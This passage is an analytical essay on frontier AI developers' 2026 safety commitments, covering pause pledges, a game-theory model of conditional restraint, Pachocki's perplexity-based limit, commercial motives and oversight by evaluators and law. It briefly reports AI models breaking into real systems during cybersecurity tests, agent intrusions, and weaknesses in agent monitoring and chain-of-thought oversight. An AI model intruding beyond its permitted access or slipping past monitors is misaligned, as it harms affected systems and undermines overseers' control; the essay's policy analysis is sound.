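3. The pause could last for years. At the next levels, the old policy implied that Anthropic had to protect its weights from state-backed thieves. Its leaders thought models might reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have such protection ready by then without stopping or nearly stopping.
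4. A pause would not persuade governments to act. A developer may be unable to show that a model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. Anthropic applied its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out a serious risk. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.
5. The promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed the next line, the company would have to stop, so they were under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, but he said he felt the pressure.

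The third and fifth premises are the most persuasive, because they draw on things Anthropic could learn only by trying to follow its policy. The second is harder to establish. Anthropic would lose ground by stopping alone, but the world would be less safe only if the danger from its rivals' lead outweighed the danger Anthropic removed by not building a more powerful model.

Critics can reply that Anthropic made its promise to pause for this situation. It had competitors in 2023 and knew that governments might not regulate them. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery and did not prompt the change. If having competitors justifies not pausing now, Anthropic should not have promised to pause in 2023. A pledge that lapses whenever competitors continue would almost never have required Anthropic to stop.

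Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and that a voluntary pause was never its main purpose. He accepts that the company was responsible for giving people the impression of a stronger commitment. But METR's original proposal also let a developer continue if its rivals were racing, provided it said openly that its scaling was no longer safe. By rewriting the policy first, Anthropic avoided having to say that. Karnofsky thinks such a statement would have been misleading because nobody could show that the danger was immediate.

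Another objection is that the company decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argued that private companies should not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", and that governments, academics and civil society should help set and oversee the thresholds. Karnofsky's account of the pressure on staff supports this argument. Version 3.0 relieves that pressure by removing the automatic consequence, so Anthropic can be more honest about a high risk but no longer has to stop when it reports one. Anthropic also judges whether it has a significant lead, and when the leading developers are only a few months apart, it can usually say that it doesn't.

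Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist attempts to extract weapons advice much better than they would have without the old promise, because people across the company knew that the goal was public and that the company's leaders supported it. Fear of embarrassment was enough to make staff finish a difficult but achievable task, though it is much less likely to make a company stop for years.

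### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would not continue developing a model that remained at the "critical" level of danger after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival.

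The 2025 framework still required OpenAI to halt development at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, GPT-6 Astra came close to that level for hacking. OpenAI paused some of its work and announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

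When a model comes near a company's thresholds, the company has the most to learn about them and the most to gain from loosening them. Whether the new rules are stricter for that model is therefore more informative than the date of the change. OpenAI did apply tougher safeguards to further training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and said that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It compared the ideal document to the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are structured arguments based on evidence, but called this an aspiration and said OpenAI was still working on a framework.

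In November OpenAI said that demanding stronger evidence of safety slowed its releases, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). By then it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI kept developing models at that level, although its 2023 framework would have required it to stop unless it judged that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk.

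Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has a broader exception. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", so it could depart from them even if no rival had released anything dangerous.

These clauses let a company do less on safety when its rivals do less, but they don't commit it to stop if the others stop. Anthropic's version 3.0 comes closest to such a commitment because, according to Time, the company promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

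### When a pause holds

A simple game shows why the conditions attached to a promise matter. Developers A and B each start with 10 points and decide whether to pause or race. Each loses 6 points to the danger if both race, and 4 if only one does. A developer that races alone also takes 5 points' worth of customers and staff from the other.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 10, B 10 | A 1, B 11 |
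| A races | A 11, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

The two companies would rather both pause than both race. But each gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose A promises to pause whatever happens. B races and gets 11 points, while A gets 1. A could raise its score to 4 by breaking the promise, so it will keep the promise only if breaking it carries a penalty of more than 3 points.

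Now suppose A promises to pause if B pauses and to race if B races. B then gets 10 points for pausing and 4 for racing, so it pauses. A could still gain a point by cheating, but a penalty of just over 1 point would prevent that. The conditional promise changes what B does and is easier for A to keep.

If only A pauses, the danger in this example still falls from 6 to 4, so the public may benefit even though A is worse off. Kaplan's argument requires the danger to rise above 6 when the less careful company leads alone. That might happen, but it is an assumption about the rival and doesn't follow from the game.

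A conditional promise also requires A to find out what B is doing. If A detects secret racing with probability *q* and responds at once, B expects 4*q* + 11(1 − *q*) points from cheating. That is less than the 10 points from pausing if *q* is above one-seventh, or about 14 per cent. Inspections have to be more reliable when a lead is more valuable. If a company racing alone took 10 points from the other instead of 5, B could get 16 points by cheating undetected, and *q* would have to exceed 50 per cent.

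Some rivals won't accept any such offer. Suppose B is behind and expects to gain 3 points by catching up in a race and lose only 1 to the danger. It then expects 12 points if both race and 10 if both pause, so it races whatever A promises. Karnofsky has rivals like this in mind when he says the prisoner's dilemma doesn't describe the industry. If he is right about even one of the leading companies, the others need a law to restrain it.

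### Pachocki's shared thresholds

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, moved towards a conditional promise in September 2026, when he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He also wrote that broader measures were necessary, and wanted company frameworks to develop into mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

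On 22 November he made a more specific proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in The Standard, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*). His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which involves reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He had warned in September that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable.

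The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, or small piece of text. If a model gives the tokens that actually appear the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Lower perplexity is better. A model that has narrowed the next token to ten equally likely options has a perplexity of 10, and one that always predicts it with certainty has a perplexity of 1 (HeadTopics, *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*, 2026).

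OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

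Under the proposal, each developer would hold back on the understanding that the others did too, which is the arrangement that works in the game. Altman and Greg Brockman defended it on that basis on 30 November, saying that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A cap may also appeal more to trailing companies than a pause would, since they could keep catching up until they reached it. The leader would have to stop first, so if OpenAI is the leader, it could give up a great deal under its own proposal.

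So far, though, Pachocki's proposal binds nobody. He did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he also did not say what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without a verifier, *q* may be too low for the promise to hold. In October, OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that pacing would need government intervention as well as collective action by the labs, and promised specific proposals later.

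Perplexity is also a poor measure to use alone. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Pachocki concedes in his essay that developers use different test and training data, and that a model can become more capable by reasoning at length without lowering its perplexity. In OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, as thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, because most of it came from later training and reasoning. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements for this reason, but he hasn't settled which ones.

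The problem of different test data is easier to solve. HeadTopics reported that Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, supported the proposal and said his company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same test data as OpenAI's models. Developers can compare base models if they can share a test set without letting anyone train on it. Still, Microsoft is OpenAI's long-standing partner, and Suleyman's support is not a commitment to stop at any particular score.

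Time inconsistency could undo the agreement even if every developer signed it. Altman and Brockman want the limits to change as confidence in safety grows. This is sensible, but each developer will be most inclined to feel confident when its next model would slightly exceed the limit. Developers would do better to agree on the numerical limits and the safety milestone for changing them before they know whose model will reach the limit first, and to let someone else decide whether they have met it.

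### Pausing without a promise

In November 2026, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic held back general releases of new frontier models and postponed a large training run. Its reasons were inadequate safeguards against misuse and the need to protect the model weights better. These closely resemble the conditions its 2023 policy set for a pause.

This might mean the promise was unnecessary, because managers who take the danger seriously will pause anyway. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. The November delays don't refute his prediction, since Anthropic presented them as its own choice rather than something its policy required. But they weaken Kaplan's claim that stopping wouldn't help anyone, unless he meant only a long stop.

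Anthropic also had less to lose from a pause after OpenAI's halt in September, and the leaders of both companies were calling for a joint slowdown. Anthropic may have acted much like a company that had made a conditional promise, although neither company had agreed to anything.

The length of the delay matters more than its timing. The 2023 promise would have required Anthropic to wait until its safeguards were good enough, even if that took years. So far, the company has announced a delay of at least six weeks. A company can choose a short pause when its business can withstand one and still refuse a long one. If Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready in January and its rivals have started larger training runs, it will have to decide whether to keep waiting, which the old promise was supposed to settle in advance.

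## Whether self-interest explains the restraint

No promise obliged Anthropic to pause in November 2026. Sceptics have a simple explanation for restraint of this kind, which is that it pays. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The measures that AI companies call restraint bring them publicity, favourable regulation or protection from lawsuits.
2. Those gains could be large enough to cover the costs.
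3. A company gives up nothing when it takes a measure that pays for itself.
4. Therefore the measures show no willingness to sacrifice.

The argument establishes only that the gains from safety measures could cover their costs. To show that they do, a sceptic has to show, case by case, that the gains were big enough and that the company expected them.

Even a measure with an obvious commercial benefit is some evidence of concern for safety. Suppose a careful company would take such a measure 90 per cent of the time, and a purely profit-seeking company would take it 60 per cent of the time. Seeing the measure should multiply the odds that the company is careful by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Five such measures would multiply the odds by 7.6 if they were independent, but they rarely are. A coming share sale, for example, could explain all five. A single measure that the purely profit-seeking company would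 take only 10 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 9. So a long list of commercially useful measures is weaker evidence than one or two that profit can't easily explain.

### Rules that hurt rivals more

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his remarks. In October 2025 he said Anthropic's strategy was "based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he called Dario Amodei's plan for federal testing a "DMV for AI", after the US offices where drivers queue for licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, countered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive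 and still be hard for newcomers to enter.

Safety rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If tests and audits cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue at its late-2026 rate of $67 billion a year. A start-up with $1 billion in revenue would pay 5 per cent.

Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, thinks closed developers have a particular reason to want such rules. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats". Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are cheaper, and Mozilla estimated in September that the best were just over four months behind the leading closed US models. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College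 London, called the timing of the calls for a slowdown "very suspicious". Both accept that the companies' safety worries are sincere, but von Thun objects to letting the companies form a "safety cartel" that decides what counts as safe and who may compete.

Amodei said in July 2026 that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic had just declined to sign a letter defending these models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it. Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all capable models, open or closed.

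Such a rule would be harder for open models to meet, even though it sounds neutral. The developer of a closed model can meet a standard against misuse by filtering requests, while people who download an open model can remove its refusals. That is a good safety reason to treat a dangerous open model more strictly. Stricter treatment would also help Anthropic's business, so Anthropic's support for the rule is weak evidence of its motive.

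The timing is less suspicious over a longer period. Amodei warned a US Senate hearing about AI and biological weapons in July 2023, when open models were no threat to his business. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 in 2025 also doesn't fit the capture theory well. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* noted that the bill's rules targeted only companies running highly capable models, to spare smaller providers. The final law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes it a poor way to keep start-ups out.

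### The leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to a few congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill would also override some state laws, including some of California's.

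Sacks's theory predicts that Anthropic would ask for a strict approval system that burdens its rivals. But safety advocates complained that its draft bill asked for too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, and thought Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic seemed to worry more about rules being used against it than about whether the government could enforce them on everyone.

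If a sceptic counts both strict and weak proposals as proof of self-interest, the charge becomes impossible to refute. The draft suggests that Anthropic wanted to limit what the government could do to it, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to shut out competitors.

Anthropic had some reason to fear the government. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that the draft bill was weakest on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, the powers a hostile president could most easily abuse. The Trump administration had already clashed with Anthropic and forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as an early translation of existing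 proposals. Cimino said Anthropic would make clearer that states keep an important role. Stanciuc (2026) also reported the planned changes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Still, the draft counts against Anthropic. In June, Amodei had called for the government to be able to block or reverse unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. But in the draft, Anthropic chose a threshold that the government would struggle to meet before anyone was hurt.

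### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

The bill led Nathan Calvin of Encode AI to ask what kind of company Anthropic really was. On 19 October he wrote that its response to critics was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, as Constantin reported. Mowshowitz summarises the nine actions Calvin held against it:

- Anthropic was expanding as fast as it could. It had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for about $500 billion in computing power, let Claude lead 26 per cent of its AI development tasks, and spent heavily on using AI to speed up research.
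- It had loosened its own rules, by dropping the promise to pause and by writing a weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment.
- It had played down problems or resisted control. It told Congress that Claude's intrusions were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, remarked that "you can't do safety from second place", and circulated the draft bill.

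The figure for computing deals is about right. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the commitments at $475 billion, and thezvi's broader count is roughly $800 billion.

Amodei replied on 21 October. He called the expansion ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, defended the looser rules as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the other three better. He then listed nine decisions that he said had been costly and good for safety. He acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each, and some are easy to think of:

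| Amodei's example | What Anthropic might have gained |
|---|---|
| Support for SB 53 and other state laws | A say in rules it would have to follow anyway |
| Strict biology filters | Less blame if someone tried to make a weapon |
| The Mythos delay | Publicity, and time to find chips |
| The call for government power to block models | Rules that burden smaller rivals more |
| The clash with the US defence department | Goodwill among staff and the public |
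| Support for limits on chip exports to China | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Favour in Washington, and less copying of its models |
| Long reports on risks | Credibility with regulators and recruits |
| 5 per cent of its stock for a public benefit fund | A better reputation just before it sold shares |

Mowshowitz thinks the decisions came at substantial cost and that none was a "nefarious scheme". But he thinks legitimate considerations, some hidden from the public, forced Anthropic to decide as it did in several cases.

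Amodei's defence is the "race to the top", his term for the idea that a company that builds AI responsibly can raise the whole industry's standards, but only if it is at the frontier. On this theory, buying chips helps safety because it keeps Anthropic in front, and holding back a model helps safety too, so the theory rules out very little. Nate Soares objects in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that a company racing only because it can't stop the race has a duty to do everything in its power to change that situation. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence development stopped.

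### What the sacrifices cost

If a measure paid for itself, profit-seeking rivals should want to copy it. This test is imperfect, because a reputation for safety is worth more to a company that has built its brand on safety, but it helps distinguish between the items on Amodei's list.

Refusing Chinese-controlled customers passes the test, if Amodei is right that no other frontier company has done it. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to majority-Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic had taken in $1.2 billion in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). At that rate, a loss of $200 million a year would be about 8 per cent of revenue. The estimate of the loss is the company's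 own. The ban's purpose was mainly national security, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to refuse money than of its caution with its own models.

The clash with the defence department was riskier. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, which a company with $14 billion in annualised revenue could afford to lose. But Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported on 5 March that the department had also declared Anthropic a US supply-chain risk. That threatened Anthropic's sales to every company with military contracts. If its leaders had seen even a 10 per cent chance of losing half their revenue, the expected loss would have been $700 million a year.

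In the end, Anthropic lost much less. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). A federal court issued an injunction in March, as the blogger Dubach notes, and ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Meanwhile, Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled to $47 billion, Particle News reported. The publicity may have helped, since Claude briefly topped Apple's US download chart. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on any of this in February, and OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the department. A company interested only in profit would probably have given in.

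The biology filters also look like a real sacrifice, because rivals use them as a sales argument against Anthropic instead of copying them. Anthropic hasn't said how much revenue the filters cost it.

The timing of new chip deals supports the sceptics' view of the Mythos delay. Anthropic began signing agreements for computing power from SpaceXAI in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and released the first Mythos-class model to the public in June. A company that was only waiting for chips would have followed much the same schedule. The safeguards may have been ready at the same time, though, so the timing doesn't refute Amodei's explanation.

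The stock contribution is worth far more money than any other item. Five per cent of Anthropic was worth about $48 billion at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, and would be worth $100 billion at the $2 trillion that some people expected before the listing. The contribution shows generosity rather than restraint, because it doesn't slow or restrict any model. Its cost falls on all the shareholders, and it doesn't weaken the founders' control, which comes from their Class F share.

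### OpenAI's postponed listing

In September 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares that year because the company had a lot to do, including "what is going to be required for safety and alignment", according to Business Today.

OpenAI had other reasons to delay its listing. When it announced in June that it had filed confidentially, it warned that "it may be a while", according to AllMind. The New York Times reported the same month that the company was considering a delay until 2027. SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply after an initial rise, and OpenAI was facing scrutiny in Washington over its agents' intrusions. Safety may have been the deciding reason, but a 2026 listing was already doubtful three months before Altman cited safety.

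It is also unclear what the delay cost OpenAI. The company has to wait for money from public investors, and its employees have to wait longer to sell shares freely. But it can still raise money privately, and it avoids selling at a bad time. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares dipped below the offer price within a week of its November listing, though they later recovered.

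Staying private could help or hurt safety. A private company can hold back a model without worrying about a daily share price. But it doesn't have to publish a prospectus, and Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a training delay and a good deal about who controls the company.

### When interest and safety diverge

A measure taken out of self-interest can still make people safer. Even if Anthropic withheld Mythos only because it was short of chips, its partners got several months to repair their software. A biology filter built to prevent lawsuits blocks the same requests as one built to prevent deaths. Anyone who wants to know how dangerous today's models are can mostly ignore why a company adopted its safety measures.

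Knowing a company's motive helps predict what it will do next. If a safety measure costs $150 million and brings $200 million in commercial benefits, a company will adopt it even if it places no value on protecting other people. If a more capable model then raises the cost to $600 million, that company will drop the measure, while one that also values the protection at $500 million will keep it. Outsiders could not have predicted this difference from the companies' earlier behaviour, because both had adopted the measure.

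The benefits of restraint can also disappear. Customers may stop rewarding caution once a cheaper model does the same work, and a government that wants faster progress may punish companies for being cautious. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post critical of Anthropic, grants that the company is under strong pressure to appear true to its values because it needs to keep its staff, but says it is very unclear what its leaders would do "when it matters most".

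A safety measure can bring a company publicity, favourable laws and goodwill only if outsiders know about it. A company that is careful only for these rewards has little reason to be careful where outsiders can't see, such as in how its own researchers use an unreleased model.

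## Outside evaluators, employees and the law as checks

Nearly everything the public knows about what AI companies have given up for safety comes from the companies' own claims. For example, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for when it had planned to start the training run it postponed. Evaluators, employees and public authorities can test such claims, but only to the extent that they can see the evidence. Their power as a check also depends on whether they can publish what they find and stop what they object to.

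### Evaluators inside the company

In his first essay on pacing, Amodei promised to let a team of embedded evaluators into Anthropic, meaning outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. He wanted them to check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

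Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But Anthropic picked its own evaluators, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. The evaluators also can't order Anthropic to do anything, while bank supervisors can order a bank to change what it does.

Anthropic has given METR, an outside evaluator, substantial access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined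 redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. CNA reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. thezvi concluded that the promise of employee-like access had not been fully met in practice, even at companies that mean well.

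The terms of four recent reviews show how much they can differ.

| Review | What the evaluators could see | What the company could do about publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Limit it to a broad summary and make redactions that the evaluators couldn't disclose |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
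| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Most internal systems that risk assessment staff use | Require narrow redactions that METR can question |

A veto can mislead readers even if the company never alters a published review. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, four of them critical, and the company blocks two of the critical ones. Readers see eight reviews, only a quarter of them critical, and the evaluators can truthfully state in each that the company changed nothing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had a veto and made no redactions. That is reassuring about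 their review, but readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic has blocked others.

The November review is better evidence of independence, because METR disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but withheld much of the reasoning behind it. METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its view of the risk, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The redacted material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers therefore have to trust METR's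 judgement about the threshold, which is what they would most want to check.

Having to share records with METR also exposed, unintentionally, a gap in Anthropic's own investigation, although METR didn't discover anything itself. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real system. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

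For OpenAI's pilot review, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to work on site under escort for three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents and gave the company a 61-page report. They didn't verify OpenAI's repairs, so outsiders have only the company's word for the fixes. The pilot ended a month before Altman's pledge, so it can't count as fulfilling that pledge.

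None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. Their influence comes from what they publish, and a company that dislikes the results can look for a more lenient evaluator next time. A company can also mislead its evaluators. METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, relied on existing documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, all supplied by Anthropic. METR warned that its methods wouldn't hold up against a developer who tried to game them. Direct access to internal systems makes such deception harder, and an audited log of the company's chip use would make it harder still.

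### What employees can reveal

Employees know things that evaluators may never think to ask about, but they can lose their jobs for speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public without retaliation.

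Several employees went public with their concerns in 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. Alberto credits his resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream just before Amodei called for a slowdown. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. His resignation is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because someone who believes nobody should build such systems would have reason to leave even the most careful company.

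David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI that autumn was more informative about how a company works. In three and a half years there, he had overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. In his resignation essay, which thezvi quotes at length, Robinson argued that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues had ever had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also thought better procedures alone wouldn't be enough, because developers lack the science to ensure that more capable models behave well when nobody is watching.

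Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". An employee has little reason to concede that about his own company unless he believes it. The claim about OpenAI's staff is more useful than a general warning because OpenAI could rebut it by showing that it has hired safety engineers from other industries.

OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his two colleagues in the same week that Robinson resigned. The three deny the company's charge that they broke its rules on sensitive information. They also say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which could be true even if the charge is correct, since a justified dismissal can also frighten the people who remain. Outsiders could judge the dismissals better if they knew whether OpenAI had dismissed people for similar breaches unrelated to safety.

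In November, enough people told Axios about worrying unreleased models that one disgruntled employee probably didn't invent the story. But most readers don't know who the sources are, so they can't tell how many had seen the evidence themselves and how many were repeating what colleagues had told them.

Counting resignations is a poor way to compare companies. If just one in 200 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees resigned in protest each year, that would be about 26 resignations, enough to fill the news. Employees' silence proves little as well, because those with valuable shares have a reason to stay and keep quiet. A resignation shows that one person found the situation bad enough to leave. To show that the company broke a promise or ignored a danger, that person has to describe something others can confirm, as Jan Leike did in 2024 when he said his team was short of computing power.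 Half a dozen sources later supported him.

### What the law can compel

Laws can require companies to disclose things they would rather keep private, though most current laws require only disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models. It proposes also requiring them to regularly engage independent evaluators.

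| Law or agreement | Disclosure | Outside audit | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Companies must publish a framework and model reports, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Not required | No power to block a release; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Not required | No power to block a release; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
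| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents and information | The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market; fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No legal duty | Companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators | Nobody can order one |

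The fines would affect a large developer very differently. At its late-2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, while three per cent of its revenue over the previous twelve months would be about $1 billion. A company deciding whether to publish an embarrassing report might disregard a $1 million fine but would have to take a $1 billion fine seriously.

Companies have reasons besides fines to obey SB 53. A company that publishes a false statement about its safety practices also risks its reputation, and the law bars retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. This protection would be most useful to people like Korbak, but it doesn't give employees a general right to share confidential information.

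The EU has much greater formal powers, but they mainly concern models on the European market, so they are poorly suited to a model that an American company uses only to build its successor. California's attorney general has some extra influence over OpenAI through the terms of its 2025 restructuring, but those terms don't apply to any other developer.

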